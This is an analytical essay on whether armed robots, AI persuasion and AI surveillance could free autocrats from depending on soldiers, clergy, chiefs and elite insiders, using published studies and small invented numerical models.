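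In late 2025 a single robot with a machine gun reportedly held a front-line position alone for 45 days, but it relied on people elsewhere. *Ukraine's robot army will be crucial in 2026* (Kirichenko, 2026) reports that it received maintenance and fresh ammunition every 48 hours. A developer told TechRadar that crews can control such robots in shifts from 50 kilometres away. These crews are much safer than infantry, but they can still refuse orders. A soldier quoted by Washington Monthly (2026) said that "only a man can pull the trigger" and that robots need men to maintain, arm and pilot them.

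A Ukrainian team flying small attack drones often has a pilot, a navigator and someone who prepares the explosives. Large drones need far more people. In 2011 the US Air Force said that keeping one Predator in the air for 24 hours took at least 168 people, including the analysts who studied its video.

Suppose a ruler has ten armed robots guarding ten positions around the clock (the numbers here are invented). Each robot needs two operators in each of three daily shifts, plus two people to repair and reload it. If the robots are partly autonomous, one pair of operators can supervise all ten.

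| Kind of system | Operators | People who repair and reload | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely operated | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Partly autonomous | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Fully autonomous | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Full autonomy needs only six fewer people than partial autonomy, but those six are the last people to see the target before the weapon fires. A mechanic can also refuse to work, but he may not know what the ruler plans to do with the robot, and the robot will keep working for a while without him. The machine gun in Ukraine could apparently go about two days between visits, which is long enough to clear protesters from a square.

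The table leaves out commanders, manufacturers, the people who run the communications network and whoever holds the codes that authorise an attack. Remotely operated robots depend heavily on the network. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) argues that their control links are vulnerable, and that navigating a battlefield takes a huge amount of computing power. Putting that computing power on board makes the robot more expensive, but otherwise the robot needs the link to reach it.

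Enemies can jam the link between a machine and its remote operator, which gives armies a reason to want more autonomy. Unarmed protesters rarely have jammers, so a ruler could use remotely operated machines against them if he trusted the operators. Mutinous soldiers might well have jammers and drones. Axe (2026) reports in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that Ukraine sent the ground robots in the autumn of 2026 and Russian drones defeated them. The same robots would probably be more effective against a crowd in a mapped city where nobody shoots back.

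Police have much less experience with robots than armies do. In July 2016, Dallas police killed a gunman with an explosive attached to a bomb-disposal robot. CNAS's *Who'll want artificially intelligent weapons?* (2016) notes that a person piloted the robot remotely. New York's police tested a patrol robot in the Times Square subway station in 2023–24, but it could not climb stairs and an officer accompanied it, so it did not reduce the number of officers needed.

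### Clearing a square and holding a city

Robots are better at destroying things than at controlling people, though they can sometimes take prisoners. *‘Robots don’t bleed’* (Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko, 2026) describes two Russian soldiers who surrendered to ground robots and drones piloted from miles away. The Ukrainian unit's commander claims this was the first time robots and drones had stormed a position and taken prisoners without infantry, which is hard to verify. People still have to search, feed and guard the prisoners.

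Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the British think tank RUSI, told Kottasová and colleagues that ground robots would probably struggle to hold territory, much like tanks without infantry. Ukrainian commanders are more optimistic. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi says that units using robots could need up to 30% fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026 and eventually up to 80% fewer, according to the Lowy Institute. Those units would still need at least a fifth of their front-line infantry. Biletskyi commands a corps known for its robots, so he has some reason to promote them.

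Holding a city that resists involves work that soldiers at the front seldom do. Someone searching a house has to open cupboards, question the family, judge who is lying and decide whom to arrest. A drone could destroy the house instead, but that would kill people whom the ruler may want to question or tax. Machines could more easily watch a checkpoint or enforce a curfew, if the ruler accepts that they might shoot people with a good reason to be out, such as a woman fetching a doctor.

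*Democracy and Robots* (Gartzke, 2020) suggests that military automation could make occupying a country less costly and perhaps lead to a second colonial era. Robots could take over dangerous patrols and supply runs, which would save soldiers' lives. But Xinjiang's authorities needed tens of thousands of extra police to control a population that was mostly not fighting them. Such recruits are easy to replace, so an occupier could still come to depend less on his generals.

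Clearing a square of protesters is more like destroying a target than holding a city. It takes hours rather than years, and a ruler who doesn't care whom he kills doesn't need to know who is in the crowd. Machines could therefore replace soldiers first in the task where refusal is most dangerous to him. This would also weaken the trade-off Svolik describes, because a ruler could keep his army small and give the machines to his police. But like Ghana's officers, he would still need other people to run the country afterwards, and his allies might decide that the killing had made him a liability.

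### Who could still say no

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears that automation will remove the soldier's power to refuse. In remarks reported by Business Today (2026), he argued that soldiers can question unlawful orders, whereas a single leader might one day control ten million autonomous drones. The Decoder describes his main concern about such weapons as too few "fingers on the button". The ability to refuse seems to have some practical value. In a survey reported in Air Force Times' *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*, American troops became 8 percentage points more willing to disobey after a reminder that shooting civilians violates international law.

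The political scientist Heather Roff made a related argument about rents on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016). A ruler doesn't have to pay autonomous weapons to stay loyal, and he could use them to frighten his coalition into supporting him instead of buying its support. She considered the objection that rulers need large bureaucracies to survive, whatever weapons they have. But a ruler can become much less afraid of his soldiers even if he still needs his tax officials.

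The alternative view is that automation moves the power to refuse to a smaller technical group. A reader of Roff's post pointed out that even robots with human operators would need fewer loyal people than an ordinary force, and that digital records would make those people easier to supervise. This view seems to describe today's systems best, but it isn't very reassuring. A ruler who can't find ten thousand soldiers willing to fire on a crowd can probably find 26 people willing to run ten robots. He can also pay them well, watch them closely and choose them from families that would suffer if he fell.

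On the other hand, each member of a small group matters more. If 50 of 1,000 soldiers refuse, the other 950 may still clear the square, but every robot may stop if one of the few engineers who can keep the network running refuses. These engineers could bargain much as Svolik's officers do, although most would find it harder to take power themselves because they have no troops.

The companies that supply the AI can also refuse. In contract talks with the Pentagon in early 2026, Anthropic insisted that the military not use its products for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any lawful purpose. On 4 March it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which will stop the department and its contractors from using the company's products in their operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Labels AI Company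 Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*, Brianna Rosen, an Oxford technology policy expert, calls this unprecedented for an American company. A supplier can withhold its help, but the customer can punish it and look for another. An autocrat could put much more pressure than this on a company in his own country, but would have less power over a foreign one.

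In principle, designers could also build weapons that refuse unlawful orders. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues that armies would reject such weapons because they want machines that act as extensions of their will. A ruler who buys machines because soldiers might disobey would be especially unlikely to want ones that can refuse orders.

A ruler who replaced soldiers with robots would still have to decide who can authorise an attack. If five officers must all approve it, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the order goes through only about 59% of the time. If any one of the five can authorise it alone, the order almost always goes through, but a plotter who wants to turn the robots on the ruler has to win over only one officer. If the ruler keeps the only code himself, no officer can block him or use the robots against him,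 but nobody can use them to defend him while he is ill or out of contact. He could give a copy to a deputy, but the deputy could then use the robots to remove him.

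## Can AI replace clergy, tribal leaders and local notables as sources of consent?

Sending soldiers or police to enforce every order is expensive, so rulers also look for people whom others already obey. Priests, chiefs and clan heads can often win acceptance for a tax or a treaty that people would otherwise resist. They can endorse the ruler, stake their reputations on him, settle disputes in a way that supports his government, or remind people of what they owe one another. A language model can now write the sermon or argue for the treaty, but people may not respond to it as they would to someone they know.

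### How an intermediary wins consent

In 1979 Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, needed religious approval for his peace treaty with Israel. The sheikh of al-Azhar, the country's leading centre of Islamic learning, gave it in a fatwa, a legal opinion based on Islamic law (Auriol and Platteau, 2016, *Religious Co-option in Autocracy*). He cited verses from the Quran and treaties that Muhammad had made. Sadat could have quoted the same verses, but he was not a religious authority.

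Settling disputes builds authority more slowly. A family that has accepted a chief's judgment about a boundary or inheritance expects to need him again, so it has a reason to cooperate when he passes on the ruler's requests.

Obligations between relatives can be even more useful. In *The Art of Political Control in China* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Mattingly studied villages where many families belong to lineages, groups that trace their descent from a common ancestor. Local officials who wanted villagers' land for development found it easier to take when lineage leaders had joined the village government, because villagers trusted these men and felt bound to them. Leaders who stayed outside the government were more likely to help villagers resist.

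In an experiment in Afghanistan, Luke Condra, Mohammad Isaqzadeh and Sera Linardi had the same man ask day labourers to give money to a hospital, sometimes dressed as a cleric and sometimes in ordinary clothes. More of them gave when he dressed as a cleric, so the position itself had an effect, beyond any personal skill at persuading.

Clergy may also succeed where a law has failed. Egypt bans female genital mutilation. Auriol and Platteau cite research showing that the practice has declined noticeably among Coptic Christians but hardly at all among Muslims. Coptic church leaders took a clear stand against it, while imams' opinions vary. The two communities differ in other ways too, so this is weaker evidence than the Afghan experiment.

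### What a cleric's support costs

Auriol and Platteau model a ruler who wants reforms that religious conservatives dislike, such as secular courts. A cleric who supports him receives pay w, but only if the ruler survives, which has probability p. He also suffers a loss of θV. V grows with the extent of the reforms, and θ, between 0 and 1, measures how strict the cleric is. He therefore supports the ruler if

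pw ≥ θV.

The loss does not depend on p, because a cleric who has compromised himself stays compromised even if the ruler falls.

In an invented example, three clerics have θ of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and V is 12, so their losses are 2.4, 6 and 10.8. A ruler who is certain to survive can win the first two by paying them 6 each. If his chance of survival drops to one half, the same pay is worth only 3, and the second cleric leaves. In the model, each departure also makes the ruler less likely to survive, so support can collapse quickly.

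The ruler knows roughly how strict the clergy are as a group but not how strict each cleric is, so he has to offer everyone the same amount. If his survival is certain, he must pay each of the three clerics 10.8 to win them all, or 32.4 in total. The head of a centralised church could instead compensate each cleric for his own loss, which would cost only 19.2, plus whatever the head wanted for himself. For this reason, Auriol and Platteau expect rulers to be more secure under a centralised religion. Catholic kings stayed in power longer than Muslim rulers between 800 and 1600, but the historians who found this pattern attribute it to differences in their armies.

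AI could reduce the ruler's costs without replacing any clerics. A system that read every sermon might estimate how strict each cleric was, and the ruler could then offer each cleric an individual price and pay about 19 instead of 32. But clerics who noticed this would have a good reason to preach more strictly than they believed, and the ruler wants the opposite.

### Why an endorsement has to be independent

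People can learn something from a cleric's approval only if he might have refused it. Suppose a believer thinks a new policy is as likely to be good as bad, and an independent cleric would endorse 90% of good policies and 30% of bad ones. If he endorses this one, the believer should think it 75% likely to be good. But a cleric who endorses everything leaves the believer at 50%, however eloquent he is. If the ruler can dictate the cleric's endorsement for half of all policies, good or bad, and the believer knows this, an endorsement should raise the figure only to 59%.

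An independent cleric's credibility hurts the ruler when the cleric refuses to endorse a policy, because the believer then thinks the policy has only a 12.5% chance of being good. This gives the ruler a reason to control the cleric, but doing so uses up the trust that made the cleric useful. Auriol and Platteau point out that a ruler may want a friendly head of the church but should avoid choosing someone from his inner circle, whose support would carry less weight.

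Al-Azhar shows how visible this control can become. In 1962, when Egypt's government opposed Israel, Al-Azhar issued a fatwa forbidding peace with Israel. In 1979 its sheikh approved that peace. In 2007 Egypt's grand mufti ruled that a driver who kills someone deliberately standing in his way is not to blame. A few days earlier, a minibus under police control had killed a woman who was trying to stop the police from arresting her sister-in-law.

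Leaders who are really independent of a ruler can also turn against him. Iran's clergy lost their wealth and privileges when the Safavid dynasty collapsed in the eighteenth century, and many of those who remained later had little reason to defend the dynasties that followed. In 1890 the shah sold a British businessman the exclusive right to produce, sell and export Iran's tobacco. Clerics, whom people trusted partly because they were independent of the shah, joined merchants and reformers in organising mass protests, and the shah had to cancel the deal.

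A ruler's own AI preacher can't threaten him like this, but it also can't withhold its approval. In January 2024 an Indian party, the DMK, showed a video it had made with AI, in which its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018, praised the leadership of his son, the chief minister of Tamil Nadu. Viewers may have enjoyed the video, but they learned nothing from it about what Karunanidhi would have thought of his son's record.

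A ruler might gain more consent by using an AI system that somebody else controls and that sometimes criticises him in public. People could learn to trust it by seeing how often it was right. But the system and whoever ran it would then have some of the power of an independent cleric.

### Chiefs who influence votes

In rural Zambia, the opinions of traditional chiefs often influence how people vote. Baldwin (2013), in *Why Vote with the Chief?*, argues that voters are making a sensible judgment about what politicians can deliver, rather than being coerced. The state has few officials in the countryside, she explains in a guest post about the article, so politicians can deliver more if they work well with the chief. A member of parliament interviewed for Baldwin's *The Paradox of Traditional Chiefs in Democratic Africa* doubted that chiefs could force people to vote for him, because each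 vote is "so hidden", but he needed their help to carry out projects such as houses for teachers.

Politicians of all parties bring chiefs gifts or cash during campaigns, according to *Electoral King Makers* (Baldwin 2015), so chiefs are not entirely neutral advisers. A chief's opinion should influence voters less if they think a gift has bought it. But they might still follow it, because a politician on good terms with the chief, for whatever reason, can get houses built.

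AI could weaken this kind of influence by making the chief less useful. If software helped a distant ministry plan the houses, order the materials and answer complaints, voters would have less reason to care whom the chief preferred. But somebody also has to persuade villagers to contribute money and labour. Chiefdoms in Zambia sometimes go years without a chief after one dies, which lets researchers measure a chief's effect. Communities with a chief receive more local public goods, partly because their members contribute more to the projects.

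### Robot preachers

Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, has used a robot called Mindar to preach since 2019. For *Exposure to Robot Preachers Undermines Religious Commitment* (2023), Jackson, Yam and colleagues surveyed 398 visitors who had just heard either Mindar or a human preacher. Each visitor received 1,000 yen, about $8, and could donate some of it to the temple. Of those who had heard the human, 80% donated, compared with 68% of those who had heard Mindar.

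The visitors were not randomly assigned to the preachers. Only 39% of those who heard Mindar believed in God, compared with 62% of the others, and the two sermons also differed. The gap in donations remained after the researchers accounted for belief and earlier donations, but other differences between the visitors could still explain it.

The researchers therefore ran a better-controlled test in a Taoist temple in Singapore. They randomly chose whether a robot or a human would preach the same sermon on a given day, and surveyed 239 visitors. People who heard the robot donated roughly a quarter less and were less willing to hand out flyers for the temple. They also rated the preacher and the temple less credible, so a ruler who used such a robot might damage the institution whose authority he wanted to borrow.

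In an online experiment, 274 participants, mostly Christians, read a sermon that Jackson himself had written. Those who believed an AI program had written it rated the author's credibility at 4.4 out of 10, compared with 7.6 among those who believed a preacher had. When asked how committed to their religion they would feel if they heard the sermon at their place of worship, the first group gave a rating of 5.4 and the second 6.4.

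Jackson and colleagues explain these results with a theory about how people choose whom to learn from. Someone who says that a blue mushroom is safe becomes much more believable after eating it, because eating it would be foolish if he were lying. Fasting and celibacy can make a priest more believable in the same way. A robot has no appetite to resist, and most people doubt that it believes anything. The online results fit this theory. Participants who thought an AI had written the sermon attributed much less of a mind to its author, and this difference statistically accounted for the AI's lower credibility.

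The effects were not overwhelming, however, since two-thirds of Mindar's listeners still gave money. Mindar also recites a fixed text, so it can't answer a parishioner's questions. The experiments predate ChatGPT, and people who talk to a chatbot every day may come to credit it with more of a mind. The experiments also measured small donations and stated feelings, not whether people would obey a ruler because a preacher told them to.

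### Government decisions made by algorithms

People who object to a machine as a spiritual guide might still accept one as an official. In a 2020 study by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, 572 people read about the European Union's budget being decided by politicians, by an AI system, or by both together. They considered politicians alone the most democratic option, but thought the joint arrangement produced equally good decisions through an equally acceptable process. They rated AI alone as less legitimate. A ruler might therefore gain acceptance for algorithmic decisions by having a person sign them, even if that person rarely changed anything.

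Acceptance also depends on whom the machine replaces. In a survey experiment on traffic enforcement in the United States, Susan Miller and Lael Keiser found that Black Americans were more favourable to automated decisions when the police force did not represent them well. Villagers who think their chief favours his cousins in disputes may also prefer software. They would still have to trust whoever set it up, and someone would have to make the losing family accept the result.

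Most of this research comes from democracies, but in 2018 the political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed Chinese internet users about social credit systems, which collect data on people and companies and reward or punish them for their behaviour. About 80% approved. Some may have been afraid to disagree, and others may not have known what the systems could do. In a later experiment with Chinese university students, Kostka, Xu Xu and Xun Cao found that support fell when they told students the government could use such systems for repression. Some of the apparent consent therefore depended on the government controlling what people heard about the systems.

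### Getting people to turn out

A ruler who wants people to vote or join a crowd needs more than their approval. Governments often mobilise people through brokers who know them, such as employers and party workers. Timothy Frye, Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi found that around a quarter of Russian employees experienced political pressure from their employer around the 2011 parliamentary election. An employer can see who took time off to vote, ask colleagues about the rest and decide who gets a bonus.

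In later survey experiments in Russia and Venezuela, the same researchers asked people how they would respond to different requests to vote. A request from an employer had more effect than one from a party activist, especially on people who feared losing their jobs or had close ties to their colleagues. The employer's request therefore worked partly because of who he was and what he could do to the worker.

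Software could take over some of the monitoring and rewards. Before a 2006 primary election in Michigan, Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter listing their own and their neighbours' voting records, and promising an updated list after the vote. Turnout was 37.8% in these households and 29.7% in those that received no letter. A computer can produce millions of such letters without a broker. But the letters worked because people cared what their neighbours thought, and a ruler can't make people care by keeping a list.

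AI might also find the people best placed to apply pressure. Yanhua Deng and Kevin O'Brien describe how Chinese officials have sent protesters' relatives and friends, often people on the state payroll, to talk them into giving up. Some of these visits failed because the visitors weren't close enough to the protesters. A model with access to family registers and phone records could pick people with closer ties. The ruler would then depend less on a lineage leader to know who is close to whom, but he would still rely on a cousin or former teacher to do the persuading.

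### How persuasive AI has become

AI can now change people's minds better than very skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants discussed political issues with either an AI system or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. On a 100-point scale, AI moved people's opinions by about 13 points, debaters by about 8 and professional canvassers by about 7.

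The AI's main advantage was the amount of information it provided. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones and participants rarely noticed the difference, so a ruler could use an AI to win people over with false claims.

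Another experiment compared AI with canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence, compared with a chat about something else.

Most of these effects faded. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 13 points to 2, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders measurably affected a new donation decision. A ruler could have an AI hold such conversations every week, but nobody has tested whether the effects would add up or people would stop listening.

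Changing opinions and getting people to act also seem to require different methods. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by almost 20 percentage points in one of two experiments. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The conversations mainly changed the opinions of people who disagreed with the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already agreed with it. AI might therefore be good at getting a ruler's existing supporters to act, which is much of what a party worker does before an election.

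Signing a petition in Britain is safe and takes a minute. Neither set of experiments shows that AI could make someone loyal to a ruler, or persuade them to join a crowd that might be shot at or to stay when others begin to leave. The participants were also paid to listen, and the persuaders were strangers to them. A lineage leader may argue less well than any of these systems, but villagers have another reason to go along with him because they have to keep living with him.

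Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-written did not make it less persuasive, which seems to conflict with the results from the temples. The results probably differ because readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas the weight of an endorsement depends on who gives it. If so, AI could replace the writers who argue for a ruler much sooner than the clergy who endorse him.

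### Rulers who governed without traditional notables

Some rulers have won consent through results instead. The People's Action Party has won every general election in Singapore since 1959, helped by rapid growth, public housing and an efficient civil service. It has also restricted its opponents and built a large network of neighbourhood organisations, so results are only part of the explanation. AI could help such a ruler most by improving services people care about, but a government that relies on results is vulnerable when they get worse.

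New ideologies can also displace old notables, but other people usually take their place. Tanzania abolished the position of chief after independence, and its ruling party then organised households into cells of about ten houses, each with a leader. Baldwin finds that most attempts to replace chiefs elsewhere failed. Mozambique's ruling party, FRELIMO, tried to assassinate chiefs during the civil war, but in 2000 its government passed a law that made many traditional leaders responsible for tasks including policing, taxation and registering the population.

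Mustafa Kemal Atatürk went further against the clergy in Turkey. In the 1920s he closed the religious colleges, banned the Sufi orders (mystical brotherhoods with large followings) and replaced religious family law with a code based on Switzerland's. He had just won a war of independence, and he offered Turks nationalism in place of religious authority. But he kept the imams, made them civil servants and had the state decide what they said on Fridays. Auriol and Platteau think the popular religion he suppressed became a means of opposition, and they cite the success of Islamic parties from the 1990s onwards. Those parties succeeded more than half a century after Atatürk died in office, so the prospect of such a backlash might not have deterred a ruler who cared only about his own lifetime.

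Fear can also keep people obedient for a long time, but even rulers who relied on it have turned back to the clergy when they were in trouble. Joseph Stalin's government closed most Soviet churches in the 1930s, but in 1943, during the war with Germany, he allowed the Orthodox Church to elect a patriarch again. Saddam Hussein ran Iraq as a largely secular dictatorship and in 1977 called Islamic law irrelevant to modern life. In 1993, after a war with Iran, defeat in Kuwait and economic collapse, he launched a Campaign for the Faith. He raised the clergy's pay and status, expanded Quran lessons in schools and sent senior party members to Quran classes for up to two years. His secret police were still feared, but he seems to have decided he needed the clerics as well.

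## How do elite splits bring rulers down, and could AI prevent them?

A ruler can usually survive losing one cleric or one general, but not if the others follow. In 1986 the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter, who had studied the end of dictatorships in southern Europe and Latin America, claimed that every transition from authoritarian rule begins, directly or indirectly, with serious divisions inside the regime. Hard-liners want to keep the regime as it is, while soft-liners want to relax it. In a passage that Biekart (2015) quotes, O'Donnell and Schmitter write that soft-liners may at first be as willing as hard-liners to use repression, but change when they realise that the regime will eventually have to justify itself through some kind of election and can't wait too long before allowing some freedoms.

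According to *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, the first critical step comes when a group inside the ruling bloc seeks support from outside it. Until then, the dispute is among people who mostly depend on the ruler, but outside support gives one side allies he doesn't control.

### How dictators have lost power

Svolik could establish how 303 dictators lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed the other 16. Svolik calls all 205 insider removals coups, whether or not soldiers took part, including Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev as Soviet leader in 1964.

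Removing a ruler doesn't necessarily end his regime. *New Data Set* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz 2014) covers 280 autocratic regimes from 1946 to 2010, and treats a change in the basic rules about who belongs to the leadership as the end of a regime. Only about 45% of leadership changes ended the regime, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. Islamic extremists assassinated Anwar Sadat hoping to end Egypt's secular regime, but Hosni Mubarak, a member of Sadat's inner circle, took over and the same ruling group stayed in power. Insiders who expect to keep their positions under a new leader have less reason to protect the old one.

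Coups have become rarer since the Cold War. SBS's *Strongmen have reason to fear the street*, which extends Svolik's data to 2012, reports that the share of autocrats ousted by revolts rose from 4% to 12% after the Cold War ended. In 2010–12, the period of the Arab uprisings, the share was a quarter. But most protests don't bring down a ruler. According to figures in Democracy Digest, 60% of dictatorships faced at least one protest of 50 people or more between 2000 and 2017, and many of these protests posed little threat.

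The rise in revolts fits a rival view that crowds cause the splits. Svolik himself points out that even in O'Donnell and Schmitter's account, mass pressure often gives insiders the initial push to defect. Counting how rulers fall can't settle this, because a single fall, like Ceaușescu's, can involve both a revolt and a split, but researchers have to put it in one category. The two views also seem compatible, since protests make insiders doubt the ruler, and visible doubts among insiders make it safer to protest.

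Neither view requires insiders to plan for democracy. *Democracy by Mistake* (2020) examines all democratisations since 1800 and finds that theories in which incumbents deliberately share or surrender power may explain up to about a third of them. It attributes much of the rest to autocrats' mistakes. AI might prevent some of these mistakes by giving rulers better information, although Mao's example shows that a ruler also has to want it.

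### How defection spreads among insiders

Defection usually begins when an insider doubts that the ruler will last, perhaps because the ruler is ill or running out of money. Defecting alone is dangerous, so the insider watches his colleagues and waits until enough of them seem ready.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minister who stays loyal earns a rent of 50 if the ruler survives and nothing if the ruler falls. If he leaves and the ruler falls, the next ruler gives him a job worth 50. If he leaves and the ruler survives, he goes to prison, which is as bad for him as losing 50. If F is the ruler's chance of falling, staying is worth 50(1 − F) and leaving is worth 50F − 50(1 − F), so he does better to leave once F is above two-thirds. If the next ruler would give him a job worth 100, he does better to leave once F is above one-half.

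Insiders with different prospects will therefore leave at different points. Suppose a ruler has ten insiders. One leaves when the ruler's chance of falling reaches 20%, eight others leave, one each at 25%, 35% and so on up to 95%, and the tenth, the ruler's brother, never leaves. The ruler currently has a 10% chance of falling, and each departure adds 10 percentage points.

When the ruler's chance of falling is 10%, everyone stays. Then protests break out and raise it to 20%. The first insider leaves, which raises it to 30%, so the second leaves too. That raises it to 40%, so the third leaves. After eight departures the ruler is certain to fall, and only his brother stays to the end.

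This resembles Kuran's chain of protesters, but an insider who leaves also takes something the ruler needs, such as a regiment or a region's votes. His departure therefore weakens the ruler as well as making the ruler look weaker.

In *Who Defects?*, Hale and Colton found a chain reaction of this kind among supporters of Vladimir Putin's party, United Russia. They surveyed the same people repeatedly during a wave of defections in 2008–12, and concluded that some left because they saw others leaving. Early defectors were typically younger, knew less and were under the least pressure to fit in. They also tended to think the regime was less popular, according to PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars. But these were ordinary citizens, who risked much less than a minister would.

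The best evidence on Russian politicians is *Elite Defection under Autocracy* (Reuter and Szakonyi, 2019), a study of 4,291 of the ruling party's candidates. Reuter and Szakonyi theorize that insiders defect when they become less certain that the regime will keep rewarding them. Defections were more common where the regime shared power with the opposition, limited access to spoils (the jobs, contracts and other benefits of power) or lacked formal institutions. A ruler who buys off an opposition leader with a good post may therefore lose the insider who expected it.

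The candidates most likely to defect had personal followings or business connections, so they could pursue their goals without the party. They are like the minister in the example above whom a new ruler would pay 100. Del Río's *Strategic Uncertainty and Elite Defections in Electoral Autocracies* summarises research showing that weak party ties and economic downturns also make defection more likely. But leaving a party is usually much safer than joining a coup, so these findings may not apply to generals.

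### Recent collapses

Sheikh Hasina had led Bangladesh for 15 years when students began protesting in mid-2024 against a quota that reserved government jobs for descendants of independence fighters. The police fired on protesters, and the army enforced a curfew. The UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people may have died. On 4 August a group of retired officers, including a former army chief, urged the army to leave the streets. According to Reuters, the serving army chief, who was related to Hasina by marriage, met with his generals that night, and they decided not to fire on civilians. Hasina fled to India the next day. The police kept repressing protesters almost to the end, and many abandoned their posts only after she had gone.

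In Syria, Bashar al-Asad had already lost foreign help when rebels attacked on 27 November 2024. Israel had badly weakened his ally Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, and Russia was busy in Ukraine. Many of his poorly paid troops abandoned their positions, and Aleppo fell within days. On 4 December he ordered a 50% pay rise for career soldiers, but by 8 December he was on his way to Moscow. His prime minister stayed in Damascus and offered to work with whoever took over.

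In September 2025, young people in Madagascar began protesting about water and power cuts. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government and appointed a general as prime minister, but the protests continued. On 11 October, an army unit called CAPSAT, which handles personnel and logistics, told soldiers to refuse orders to shoot and joined the protesters. The same unit had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009. On 14 October, parliament voted to remove him and a CAPSAT colonel took over. Rajoelina had won elections, so he was not a dictator in the usual sense.

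All three leaders fell when they lost their armed forces. Most of their civilian officials did not resign first, and in Syria many went on to work for the new government. Bangladesh and Madagascar fit the view that protests cause elite splits, while in Syria the pressure came from a rebel army. These cases are little evidence of how often armies desert, because they include only leaders who fell. Iran's rulers, for example, kept enough armed men on their side to crush the protests of 2025–26.

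An elite split is not always necessary to bring a ruler down. An American raid removed Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro from power in January 2026, but most of his regime survived and his vice-president succeeded him. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, suggests that his removal may give the remaining insiders more independence.

### Detecting plots

AI could help a ruler stop a split by finding the plotters early. Kling's *1984 finally has arrived* quotes Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright, who argue that AI makes it much cheaper for despots to monitor their opponents. Insiders are a different target because there are few of them, they often know how the state watches people, and some of them run the surveillance.

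With so few people to watch, a ruler can check every warning, but each mistake does him more harm. Suppose a system watches 200 senior people, of whom four are plotting. It catches three plotters and wrongly flags 5% of the 196 loyal people, or about ten. The ruler can investigate all 13 in a week. But if the ten loyal ones learn that he suspects them, they may start to doubt that he will keep rewarding them. By Reuter and Szakonyi's reasoning, this doubt makes them more likely to defect.

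China has already used AI to watch its own officials. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported on a system called Zero Trust, which could search more than 150 government databases for signs of corruption, such as unusual property transfers. It had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012, although the trials covered only about 30 counties and cities. Corruption often leaves records, but plotters can avoid leaving any by talking in person.

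A warning also has to reach the ruler. When Brezhnev and his allies plotted against Khrushchev, the head of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, was on their side. A former bodyguard warned Khrushchev's son, but Khrushchev failed to act on it in time. A modern ruler could get reports directly from an AI system, but he would still have to trust whoever maintained it, and believe the reports when they were about his friends.

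More surveillance could also make allies trust the ruler less. Svolik argues that secrecy makes power-sharing harder, and that regular meetings of a politburo or ruling council help because they let the ruler and his allies check on one another. This can keep a misunderstanding from turning into a needless confrontation. With AI surveillance, the ruler would see what his allies were doing, but they would learn nothing about his intentions and might assume the worst.

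If surveillance worked well enough, the ruler might become an established autocrat, safe from his allies. He could still lose power in other ways. An uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein and a stroke killed Stalin. There seems to be no published test of AI against real coup plotters, and a ruler who had run one would probably keep the results secret.

### Running the state without them, and paying them less

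If AI can keep a ministry working after its minister leaves, his departure does less damage to the ruler. In the example of the ten insiders, suppose each departure now adds only 5 points to the ruler's chance of falling. When protests raise that chance to 20%, the first insider leaves, and then the second. Their departures raise it to 30%, but the third insider won't leave below 35%, so the defections stop.

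The ruler may then pay his insiders less, since he needs them less. In our earlier example, an AI system that could do most of an elite's job cut the elite's rent from 50 to 15. If the minister's rent falls by that much while his other prospects stay the same, he will leave once the ruler's chance of falling exceeds 57%, instead of 67%. For simplicity, suppose the pay cut lowers the thresholds of all nine potential defectors by 10 points.

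| Situation | Quiet times: insiders who leave | Quiet times: chance the ruler falls | Protests: insiders who leave | Protests: chance the ruler falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0 | 10% | 9 | 100% |
| AI keeps ministries running, rents unchanged | 0 | 10% | 2 | 30% |
| AI keeps ministries running, rents cut | 2 | 20% | 4 | 40% |
| Rents cut, but AI fails when people leave | 9 | 100% | 9 | 100% |

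AI makes each defection less harmful, but cutting insiders' rents makes defection more likely. Compared with a ruler without AI, one who has working AI and pays lower rents is much safer during protests but twice as likely to fall in quiet times. He would be safest if he bought the AI and kept paying his insiders as before, although he would then save nothing on rents.

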